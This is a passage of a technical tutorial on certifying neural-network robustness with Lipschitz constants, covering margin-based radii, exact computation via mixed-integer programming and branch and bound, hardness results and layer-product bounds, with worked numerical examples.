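Doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the hyperplane, so the training algorithm has to fix a scale. It usually requires |f(x)| ≥ 1 at every training example, with equality at the nearest ones. The distance from the hyperplane to the nearest example is then 1/‖w‖, so maximising it means minimising ‖w‖. A support vector machine therefore has the smallest Lipschitz constant of any linear score that separates the training examples with |f(x)| ≥ 1.

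### One constant for all the scores

The scores of a classifier with many classes form a vector, F(x) = (F_1(x), F_2(x), …). This vector has a Lipschitz constant too, the smallest L for which ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that an ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

margin / (√2 · L)

cannot change the predicted class.

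To see where √2 comes from, let c be the predicted class and j any rival. Suppose a perturbation δ changes F_c by a and F_j by b, so that the gap F_c − F_j changes by a − b. Both a and b are entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to (1, −1) and (a, b) gives

|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖

A perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖. The winning score and a rival's cannot both change by the full L‖δ‖, because the whole vector would then move farther than that. In the worst case, the winning score falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount, which narrows the gap between them by √2 · L‖δ‖. The gap was at least as large as the margin before the perturbation, so it stays positive as long as √2 · L‖δ‖ is less than the margin.

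This certificate is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

For other norms, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy-Schwarz, and the factor becomes the dual norm of (1, −1), which is 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This equals √2 for ℓ2 perturbations, 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1. L must then be defined with the ℓp norm on both the inputs and the score vector. The same factor appears in several forms. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) has 2^((p−1)/p), and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write 2^(1−1/p). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, multiply the margin by the reciprocal, 2^(1/p)/2.

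*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) gives the ℓ2 radius as margin/(√2·L) and the ℓ∞ radius as margin/(2L), but L stands for a different constant in each formula. Using the ℓ2 constant in the ℓ∞ formula can make the radius too large by a factor of up to √(d/2), where d is the number of input values. That factor is about 39 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values.

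An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that the factor of 2 for ℓ∞ cannot be lowered in general. The entries of the training inputs are all 0 or 1, so any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞. Each class's score is minus the distance to the nearest training input of that class. The score vector has Lipschitz constant 1, and the margin at every training input is 1, so the certified radius is 1/2. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius at all of these inputs, because if two inputs 1 apart have different classes, at least one of them has a boundary point within 1/2.

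These theorems need a strict inequality because the top two scores can be equal at exactly the certified radius, and the class then depends on how the software breaks ties. Zhang and colleagues use one, while Brau and colleagues include perturbations of exactly the certified radius, which is correct only if ties go to the original class.

### One constant for each pair of classes

A year before Tsuzuku and colleagues, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had bounded the differences between scores directly. For the predicted class c and a rival j, let L_cj be the Lipschitz constant of F_c − F_j. This difference is a single score, so the two-class theorem applies to it, and class j cannot overtake class c within a distance of

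(F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / L_cj

The smallest of these distances over all rivals is a certified radius for the classifier.

Hein and Andriushchenko prove this by integrating the gradient of the difference along the segment from x to x + δ and applying Hölder's inequality. Their theorem assumes that the scores are continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks, and they used a smooth approximation of ReLU in their experiments. For piecewise-linear scores, the bound follows from adding up the changes piece by piece along the segment. F_c − F_j is continuous and piecewise-linear, so L_cj is the greatest length of g_c − g_j on any piece, where g_c and g_j are the gradients of the two scores on that piece.

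The pairwise radius is never smaller than the radius from the whole vector, because each rival's gap is at least as large as the margin and its constant L_cj is at most √2 · L. The limit on L_cj follows from the proof of the √2 bound, which showed that no gap can change by more than √2 · L‖δ‖.

The pairwise radius can be much larger, as a classifier with three linear scores shows:

F_A = 5, F_B = 3 + 2x1, F_C = 2 + 6x2

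At (0, 0) the classifier predicts class A. Class B's score is 2 lower and can gain on A's by at most 2 per unit of distance, so a tie requires a distance of at least 1. Class C's score is 3 lower but can gain 6 per unit, so a tie requires only 0.5. The pairwise radius is therefore 0.5, which is exact because A and C tie at (0, 0.5). C limits the radius, although B is the runner-up. The score vector has Lipschitz constant 6 and the margin is 2, so the √2 formula gives 2/(√2 · 6), or about 0.24. This formula combines the small gap to B with the steep slope of C, although no single rival class has both.

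One can also use the sum of the two scores' separate constants, L_c + L_j, in place of L_cj. This assumes that the winning score falls as fast as it can while the rival rises as fast as it can. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) starts from this assumption, calls it conservative, and in an appendix replaces the sum with L_cj, which it calls the "margin Lipschitz constant". The sum is never smaller than L_cj, because the length of g_c − g_j is at most the sum of the lengths of g_c and g_j. The sum is much larger than L_cj when both scores rise in the same direction, since their shared slope cancels in the difference. Hein and Andriushchenko's constants were up to 8 times smaller in experiments than those obtained from separate scores, but part of that reduction came from considering only inputs near the one in question.

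In most networks the last layer is linear, which makes the pairwise constants cheap to bound. Write F_i(x) = w_i · h(x) + b_i, where h(x) is the output of all the earlier layers and L_h is their Lipschitz constant. Then

L_cj ≤ L_h · ‖w_c − w_j‖

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give this version and use it in their experiments. Bounding L_h is the difficult part, and one bound covers all pairs.

If the radius ε is fixed in advance, certifying an input takes one comparison per rival. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) states the condition that every gap must be greater than L_cj · ε. The check takes milliseconds per input.

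### Scores that differ while the predictions agree

The same classifier can have many different score vectors, and the √2 formula gives them different radii. For example, the small classifier's single score f can be written as (f, 0) or (f/2, −f/2), since the difference between the two scores is f in both cases. The vector (f, 0) changes exactly as much as f does, so its constant is 6 and the radius at the input (2, 0) is 3/(√2 · 6), or about 0.354. The vector (f/2, −f/2) changes only 1/√2 times as much as f, so its constant is 6/√2, or about 4.24, and the radius is 0.5. The pairwise formula gives 0.5 for both.

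More generally, adding the same function to every score doesn't change the predictions or the gaps between scores, but it can change the vector's constant. If we add 100x1 to all three scores of the linear example, the pairwise radius remains 0.5, but the radius from the √2 formula falls from 0.24 to about 0.008, and the radius from separate constants falls from 0.5 to about 0.01.

Subtracting the average score from every score undoes such a shift. This subtraction is an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector, so it cannot increase L. With two classes, it turns (f, 0) into (f/2, −f/2) and recovers the pairwise radius. In the three-class example, it raises the radius only from 0.24 to 0.28, and the pairwise formula still gives a larger radius.

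Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the radius. The small classifier's margin at (2, 0) becomes 30, its constant becomes 60, and 30/60 is again 0.5. But it does change the confidence that many classifiers report, which they compute by converting the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. For the scores (3, 0), softmax gives the first class a probability of about 95%. For (30, 0), it gives the second class a probability of only about one in ten trillion, though the boundary has not moved. Tsuzuku and colleagues calculate their certificate from the scores before softmax.

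The ratio of margin to constant explains the comparison by Brau and colleagues, which used a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. The margin of the network with constant at most 1 can fall by at most √2 per unit of distance, so its certified radius of 0.24 corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. The standard network, ResNet-56, lost a margin of 10.2, about thirty times as much, within a distance of 0.07. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) also points out that training for a larger score margin does not necessarily move the boundary farther away.

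### Converting a radius between norms

A perturbation that changes each of d input values by at most s has an ℓ2 norm of at most √d · s. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, and r alone does not guarantee a larger one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009, which is about 2.3 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

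Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius of r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of r, because the largest change to any single coordinate is never greater than the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

Computing the radius directly in the required norm usually gives a larger guaranteed radius than converting one from another norm. For the small classifier at (2, 0), converting the ℓ2 radius gives 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, while using the ℓ∞ constant gives 0.43. With exact constants, the direct radius is never smaller, because the ℓ1 norm of a gradient is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm. Quoting the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 as an ℓ∞ radius without converting it would be wrong, because the class can change just beyond 0.43.

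Converting a certified radius from one norm to another can make a good certificate look poor. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network on 28 by 28 pixel images to have large certified radii, and reached a median ℓ2 radius of 1.02. They convert this to 0.036 in ℓ∞ and concede that an earlier method, which needs more computation, did better in that norm. It protected more than 94% of examples against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. But an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1, about a tenth of 1.02. The ℓ2 certificate also rules out some attacks that the ℓ∞ one cannot. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 norm of 1, so for more than half of the test images no change to one pixel can alter the prediction.

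### Certified robust accuracy

Certified robust accuracy, which Murray calls verified robust accuracy, counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that are certified to a chosen radius ε. The table lists five test inputs for the small classifier, which misclassifies the last one.

| Input | True class | Score | Certified ℓ2 radius | True distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
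| (3, 1) | positive | 10 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| (2, 0) | positive | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| (1.5, 0) | positive | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| (0, 0) | negative | −3 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| (−1, 0) | positive | −6 | 1.00 | 1.55 |

The ordinary accuracy is 80%. Certified robust accuracy is also 80% at ε = 0.2, but it falls to 60% at 0.4 and 20% at 0.55. The classifier is still correct and robust on 60% of the inputs at 0.55, because (2, 0) and (0, 0) are both more than 0.55 from the boundary, but the certificates are too small to prove it.

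The input (−1, 0) has the second-largest certified radius in the table, but it never counts, because its predicted class is wrong. Some papers define the margin so that a misclassified input has a radius of zero. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, for example, defines it as the correct class's score minus the highest other score, or zero if that difference is negative. This definition works only on a test set, where the labels are known.

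### How much the certificate gives away

Tsuzuku and colleagues break the gap between a certified radius and the true distance into steps. Dividing the margin by a computed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant gives the smallest radius. The exact global constant would give a larger radius, and a constant for the neighbourhood of the input would give a still larger one. The true distance is at least as large as any of these. For the small classifier at (2, 0), the three radii are 3/10 = 0.3, 3/6 = 0.5 and 3/5 = 0.6, and the true distance is also 0.6.

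They estimated the factor gained at each step for an ordinary network and for the one they had trained to have large certified radii.

| Step | Small classifier at (2, 0) | Ordinary network | Network trained for large radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the computed bound to the global constant | 1.67 | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| From the global to the local constant | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| From the local constant to the nearest adversarial example | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.15 |

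The figures for the two networks are estimates, because Tsuzuku and colleagues used the steepest gradients they could find instead of the exact Lipschitz constants, and the distances found by an attack instead of the true distances. For the ordinary network, the attack's median adversarial perturbation had length 0.97, but the median certified radius was 0.012, enough to guarantee that changing nine pixels by one brightness level each won't change the classification. Most of this roughly eighty-fold gap comes from the first step, where the computed bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the steepest slope that the search found.

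## Computing the constant exactly for a network

Using the exact Lipschitz constant instead of a computed bound would remove that forty-fold slack, but finding it requires comparing the gradients of all the pieces. The function f(x) = ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) − ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2) − 3 has only four pieces. A network with a few dozen units can have far too many to list, so exact algorithms try to rule out most of them without examining each one. The largest network solved exactly in the experiments below has 90 hidden units.

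### Counting the pieces

A network with 100 ReLU units has 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Many of these patterns never occur if the network has more units than inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit bends along one hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. With 100 units, the limit is 101 regions for one input, 5,051 for two and about 19 trillion for ten. All 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur only if the network has at least 100 inputs.

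A function with three units and two inputs shows how patterns go missing:

h(x) = ReLU(3x1) + ReLU(−2x1 + 2x2) + ReLU(−2x1 − 2x2)

The three bends cross at the origin and make six regions, so two of the eight on-off patterns never occur. The units cannot all be on, because the last two are both on only where x1 is negative, where the first is off. They cannot all be off either, because at least one of the last two is on wherever x1 is negative.

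The same function shows why a simple search can miss the steepest piece. At (1, 0) only the first unit is on, and the gradient is (3, 0), with length 3. The two neighbouring regions have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), with length about 2.24. A search that starts at (1, 0) and moves to a neighbouring region only if its gradient is longer would stay in the first region and miss the one containing (−1, 0), where the gradient is (−4, 0), with length 4.

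Gradient-based search doesn't help find the largest slope, because the slope is constant within each region and its gradient there is zero. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, instead tried simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to avoid getting stuck. On a ten-layer network with two inputs and 20 units per layer, the largest slope it found was 5.77, while a fine grid over the inputs found 17.1. Grid search works only for networks with about five inputs or fewer.

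Adding layers multiplies the number of linear regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) lists these regions one layer at a time, cutting each region of the earlier layers along the bends of the next layer's units. The method then uses a linear program (an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints) to check which of the smaller regions have an interior. With d inputs and k hidden layers of n units, the number of regions is at most on the order of n^(kd).

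Even a network with one input can have exponentially many linear pieces. The function ReLU(2x) − 2ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Composing n copies of it gives a sawtooth with 2ⁿ pieces, a fact that Li, Liu and You (2026) use in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*. Twenty copies use only 40 units and give more than a million pieces.

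The constant depends only on the distinct formulas, but a list of regions can repeat the same formula many times. Zanotti (2025), in *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, proves that a function of d inputs with n distinct formulas needs at most n^(d+1) pieces, up to a constant factor, and that some functions come close to this limit.

### Why no shortcut is known

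Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. A large number of linear pieces would not be enough to show this, since an algorithm might find the steepest one without checking the rest. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the network's description.

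Their proof turns the on/off states into the unknowns of another hard problem. In the small classifier, let σ1 and σ2 be 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. The gradient is σ1(3, 4) + σ2(3, −4), and its squared length is

(3σ1 + 3σ2)² + (4σ1 − 4σ2)²

This equals 0, 25, 25 and 36 for the four patterns, so the constant is √36 = 6. With n units, finding the constant means maximising a similar sum of squares over 2ⁿ choices of zeros and ones, a problem known to be NP-hard. For any such sum, Scaman and Virmaux build a network with as many inputs as units and linearly independent normals. Every pattern then occurs at some input, so the pattern on the steepest piece solves the maximisation problem.

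For a fixed number of inputs d and a fixed number of layers, listing the regions takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d. Froese and colleagues show that under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that a certain logic problem takes exponential time, no algorithm can achieve an exponent that grows more slowly than d.

The proof starts from a graph whose nodes are each coloured with one of k colours. The problem is to decide whether one node of each colour can be chosen so that every two chosen nodes are connected, which is hard when k is large. The proof uses a network with one hidden layer and k + 1 inputs. The first k inputs encode the chosen nodes, and each valid node and each valid connection adds a narrow spike to the output. Changing the last input shifts the position on all the spikes at once, so the slopes of the active spikes add up. With T = k + k(k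 − 1)/2, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if a suitable choice exists and at most 8T² − 8 if it doesn't. For three colours, these values are 288 and 280. Anyone who could compute the constant exactly could therefore solve the graph problem.

The problem is hard for deep networks even when they have only one input. Li and colleagues study controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step and whose output is also a piecewise-linear function of the input. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant of every one-input ReLU network within a factor below 22/21. Their proof matches the 2ⁿ pieces of a sawtooth function with the 2ⁿ ways to make n statements true or false.

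Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers and no limit on the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues show this by starting with a one-hidden-layer network g for which it is hard to tell whether the output is ever positive, then passing its output through another ReLU. If g is never positive, ReLU(g) is zero everywhere and its constant is 0. Otherwise, its constant is positive. An algorithm that approximates the constant within any factor would therefore distinguish the two cases. Jordan and Dimakis had earlier ruled out, for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, approximation within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. If P ≠ NP, every fast method that always returns a valid upper bound must give extremely loose bounds on some networks.

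Computing the constant in the Euclidean norm is still hard when the network is convex. Input-convex networks have no negative weights after the first layer, which makes their output a convex function of the input. One can minimise such a function in polynomial time, whereas *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) notes that minimising a general ReLU network is NP-hard. But the network in Scaman and Virmaux's hardness proof is already convex, because it is a sum of ReLUs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, show that the number of inputs also stays in the exponent of the running time for such sums, even if each unit has whole-number weights with at most nine nonzero.

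Other norms can be easier. For ℓ1 perturbations, the slope of a piece is the largest absolute entry of its gradient. Froese and colleagues find the maximum slope of an input-convex network with 2d linear programs, one for each entry and sign. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they need 2^d programs, one for each combination of signs, which is practical for ten inputs but not for an image.

### The trap at kinks

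PyTorch can return the wrong slope at a bend because automatic differentiation applies the chain rule step by step. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, automatic differentiation returns twice the value the software uses for the derivative of ReLU at zero. The result is 0 if that value is 0 and 2 if it is 1. It is correct only under the unusual convention of ½.

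A slope that is too low at a single point doesn't affect the maximum over all points, because nearby points give the correct slope, but a slope that is too high can raise it.

Jordan and Dimakis deal with this by comparing two sets of gradients at each kink. The generalized Jacobian, which is the set of weighted averages of the nearby gradients, gives the correct constant. The other set contains every result the chain rule can produce if each ReLU whose input is zero may have any derivative from 0 to 1. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at zero, the generalized Jacobian contains only 1, but the chain rule can produce any value from 0 to 2.

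They prove that the two sets are equal for networks in general position. General position means that wherever the bends of several units meet, each additional bend lowers the dimension of their intersection by one. In the plane, two bends may cross at a point, but three may not. The small classifier satisfies this condition, and at the origin, where its two bends cross, the chain rule gives the same rhombus as the generalized Jacobian. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) violates the condition because both of its units bend at x = 0.

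Almost every network is in general position, since the exceptions require exact coincidences among the weights and biases. But a tiny change that removes a coincidence can change the constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1. Replacing the first term with ReLU(x + 0.01) turns both units on between −0.01 and 0, where the slope becomes 2, so the constant doubles. The same happens for any positive shift, however small.

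### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm, LipMIP, turns the search for the steepest piece into a mixed-integer program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be 0 or 1. Solvers for such programs can take exponential time but are often much faster in practice.

For the small classifier on the box where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, each unit gets a variable aₖ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The first unit's input always lies between −7 and 7, so the constraint

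−7(1 − a₁) ≤ 3x1 + 4x2 ≤ 7a₁

ties a₁ to the input. If a₁ = 1, the middle expression must be at least 0, and if a₁ = 0, it must be at most 0. A similar constraint applies to a₂. The gradient is (3a₁ + 3a₂, 4a₁ − 4a₂), and for ℓ∞ perturbations the program maximises its ℓ1 norm, |3a₁ + 3a₂| + |4a₁ − 4a₂|. The answer is 7, with the first unit on and the second off.

In a deeper network, the gradient involves products of an on/off variable a and a quantity u from a later layer. If u is known to lie between l and h, four linear inequalities force y to equal a·u:

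l·a ≤ y ≤ h·a and u − h(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ u − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first pair makes y zero, and if a = 1, the second pair makes y equal to u. LipMIP needs these ranges in advance, so it works on a bounded set of inputs. It covers ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, whose dual norms fit into linear constraints, but not ℓ2. When a unit's input is exactly zero, LipMIP allows the unit to be either on or off, so its answer is exact only for networks in general position. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it would return 2 although the true constant is 1, but an overestimate is still safe for a certificate.

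Jordan and Dimakis tested LipMIP on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average to compute the exact constant over a box extending 0.1 from its centre in each pixel. Letting the on/off variables take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, which took 0.23 seconds and gave an upper bound 39% above the exact constant. The steepest gradient at randomly chosen points was 42% below the exact constant. CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients, was 37% too low on these networks and 28% too high on another set, so its estimates are not reliable as upper or lower bounds.

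### Branch and bound

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) repeatedly splits the input space, continuing only in regions that might contain the steepest piece. It works for any ℓp norm and can compute the constant globally or over a bounded region. On the small classifier, it finds the global ℓ2 constant in two splits.

At the start, both units are undecided, so σ1 and σ2 can each be anything from 0 to 1. The first entry of the gradient, 3σ1 + 3σ2, then lies between 0 and 6, and the second, 4σ1 − 4σ2, lies between −4 and 4. Taking the largest absolute value of each entry gives (6, 4), whose length is about 7.21. No gradient can be longer, because raising the absolute value of an entry never shortens a vector. This bound is not exact, because the first entry is 6 only if both units are on, and the second is then 0.

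| Region | First entry | Second entry | Upper bound | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plane | 0 to 6 | −4 to 4 | 7.21 | split on the first unit |
| First unit on | 3 to 6 | 0 to 4 | 7.21 | split on the second unit |
| First unit off | 0 to 3 | −4 to 0 | 5 | discard once the lower bound is 6 |
| Both on | 6 | 0 | 6 (exact) | lower bound becomes 6 |
| Only the first on | 3 | 4 | 5 (exact) | discard |

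The algorithm always splits the region with the highest upper bound. When a region has no undecided units left, the score has a single formula on it, and the length of that formula's gradient is a lower bound on the constant. After the second split, the lower bound is 6. The region where the first unit is off has an upper bound of 5, so the algorithm discards it without splitting it.

Before keeping a new region, the algorithm solves a linear program to check that some input lies in it. It then fixes any other undecided units whose state the new constraints determine. In the three-unit function h, for example, if the first two units are off, the third must be on. In a deeper network, the algorithm splits on a unit in the earliest layer that still has undecided ones. That unit's input is an affine function of the network's input throughout the region, so the cut is flat and both parts are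 convex.

Every split makes two non-empty regions, so a network with p activation regions leads to at most 2p − 1 subproblems. That limit is 7 for the small classifier, and the search solved 5. Strict inequalities define the regions and exclude the kinks, so the algorithm correctly finds a constant of 1 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The search can stop at any time, and the exact constant will lie between the slope of the steepest piece solved so far and the highest upper bound still on the list. On a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 30 units, over a box of side 0.1, the first ℓ2 upper bound was 139.8 after 0.2 seconds. The bound was 30.7 after 19 seconds, and the algorithm found the exact value, 19.5, after 79 seconds.

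In rare cases, rounding in the linear-program solver can cause it to accept an activation pattern that no input produces. Bhowmick and colleagues point out that the reported constant may then be too large, which makes a certificate weaker but still valid.

ExLipBaB, by Splittgerber, extends the method to any continuous piecewise-linear network, including those with GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values, or MaxMin, its version for pairs. A MaxMin pair has two states, one for each order of its values, and the cut between them is where the values are equal. Rewriting such a network with ReLUs is possible but would make it larger and slower to search. As a check, Splittgerber ran ExLipBaB on the four ReLU networks from the LipBaB experiments and got the same constants to more than ten decimal places.

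ExLipBaB can also start from a lower bound found by sampling gradients. With 5 million sample points, the bound was 1.677 for a small ReLU network whose constant is 1.74. Starting from this bound greatly reduced the number of regions held in memory but not the number of splits, because the search must split every region whose upper bound exceeds the true constant. On a larger MaxMin network whose constant is 4.23, 5 million points gave a bound of 1.629. A certificate based on the steepest sampled gradient would have given radii 2.6 times too large.

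### What the exact constants show

Splittgerber compared ExLipBaB with the layer-product bound, which multiplies the constants of the layers, and with LipSDP, which computes an upper bound by semidefinite programming. The simplest test used networks trained to reproduce |x|, whose constant is 1. Over 20 random starts, ExLipBaB gave a mean exact constant of 1.15 for the ReLU networks, compared with 1.62 from LipSDP and 3.12 from the layer product. For GroupSort networks, the figures were 1.01, 1.30 and 1.62, in the same order. The exact computation took 0.03 seconds.

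The other tests used small networks that predict one or more numbers from tabular data about abalone, wine or bicycle hire. All the constants are global and for the ℓ2 norm, and the computations ran on a desktop computer.

| Data and layer sizes | Activation | ExLipBaB | Time | LipSDP | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | ReLU | 11.21 | 21 s | 11.22 | 14.27 |
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 358 s | 8.83 | 10.41 |
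| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | ReLU | 1.74 | 37 s | 1.84 | 5.86 |
| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | MaxMin | 2.79 | 2.4 s | 2.87 | 3.78 |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1 | ReLU | 2.62, not exact | unfinished after 12 h | 1.19 | 5.86 |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 377 s | 4.70 | 6.10 |
| Bicycle hire, 13-20-16-8-3 | ReLU | 10,802 | 10.9 h | 5,895 | 30,848 |
| Bicycle hire, 13-20-16-8-3 | MaxMin | none | unfinished after 24 h | 9,946 | 13,145 |

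Some of these entries are uncertain. Splittgerber's caption for the larger wine network refers to the bicycle data, but the table's heading and the text both refer to the wine network. The larger network's layer product for ReLU, 5.86, is identical to the smaller network's, as is a third estimate not shown here, so the numbers may have been copied by mistake. Splittgerber does not state whether 2.62, from the unfinished run, is an upper or a lower bound. For the smaller wine network with ReLU, Splittgerber reports a 10% improvement over LipSDP, but 1.74 is only about 5% below 1.84.

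LipSDP should never return less than the exact constant, but for the bicycle network it returned 5,895 against an exact 10,802 because the solver had not converged properly. On the smaller wine network, a more accurate variant of LipSDP also failed, returning 1.30 against an exact 1.74, so the table shows the result of a different variant. Without the exact values, such errors would be easy to miss, and certificates based on those low values could be false.

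Running time depends on more than network size. The abalone network with ReLU has 32 hidden units and up to 4.3 billion activation patterns, but ExLipBaB finished in 21 seconds. It took longer on the smaller wine network, which has 24 units. Splittgerber suspects that the more complex wine data led to a function with more pieces. On the larger wine network, ExLipBaB took about six minutes with MaxMin but did not finish in 12 hours with ReLU.

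### When the exact constant is worth its cost

Exact computation makes most sense for a small network whose constant is needed only once, such as a finished model that makes predictions from a table of sensitive data. On the abalone data, the exact constant was about 0.1% smaller than the LipSDP bound for the ReLU network, but almost 50% smaller for the MaxMin network. For a classifier, halving the constant would double every certified radius. Branch and bound gives valid upper and lower bounds throughout, so running it for a few minutes shows how much the upper bound could still improve.

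Exact computation is also useful for testing faster methods and for studying how training affects the constant. Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to compare training methods on a synthetic dataset. Training with a penalty on the squared weights gave a higher constant than training with no penalty, although one might expect the penalty to lower it. Training on adversarial examples lowered the constant most. An upper bound that becomes looser during training, as several did in their experiments, could have hidden these differences.

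Exact computation is too slow to use during training, because the constant has to be recomputed after every update. It is also infeasible for large image classifiers. If only a few inputs need certificates, it may be better to check them directly. Mixed-integer programs can do this exactly by encoding only the calculation of the scores, while LipMIP has to encode the calculation of the gradient too. The Lipschitz constant takes more work to find, but once it is known, each new input can be certified by computing its margin and dividing by the constant.

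## Bounding the constant cheaply from the layers

Each layer of a network can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, and the product of these factors is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This layer-product bound takes little computation, even for image classifiers far too large for exact search. For the classifier f(x) = ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) − ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2) − 3, the bound is 8 and the exact constant is 6, so using the bound reduces the certified radius at (2, 0) from 0.5 to 0.375. The radius can shrink far more in large networks, and several newer methods recover part of the loss.

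### Multiplying the layers

A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds the biases and applies ReLU to each entry. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. Adding the biases does not change the distance between two vectors. ReLU never increases that distance, because |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| is at most |a − b|. The layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W‖.

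If the input moves by δ, the first layer's output moves by at most ‖W₁‖‖δ‖, the second layer's by at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖‖δ‖, and so on. For a network with K layers,

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

The chain rule gives the same bound. On any piece, the matrix of gradients is W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁, where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying by D never lengthens a vector, so the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms bounds the norm of this matrix for every on-off pattern. This bound requires no search over the patterns, but it also covers patterns that no input produces.

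In the small classifier, the first matrix has rows (3, 4) and (−3, 4), and it turns a step (a, b) into a vector of squared length 18a² + 32b². For a step of length 1, the maximum squared length is 32, so the spectral norm is √32. The second matrix is the single row (1, −1), with norm √2. The product of the two norms is √64 = 8.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Multiplying the norms of the two layers gives a bound of 7 × 2 = 14, twice the exact constant of 7.

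Szegedy and colleagues made the first such calculation for an image network in 2013. They obtained bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of these eight bounds is about 793,000. With that constant, a margin of 10 would guarantee an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.000009, whereas changing one pixel by a single brightness level moves the input a distance of 0.004.

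Their calculation assumes that max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window of an image, never increase the distance between two inputs. This is true if the windows don't overlap, but AlexNet's do. One value can be the largest in four windows at once, and raising it by 1 then changes four outputs by 1 each, which is a Euclidean distance of 2. For the product of the layers' constants to be a valid bound for AlexNet, it needs an extra factor of 2 for each pooling layer.

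Many later networks are built from blocks that add their input x to a function of it, g(x). Luo and colleagues show that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so each block's constant is at most 1 plus that of g. ResNet-56 has 27 of these blocks, so even if every g had a constant of 1, the product of the block bounds would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

### Computing a spectral norm

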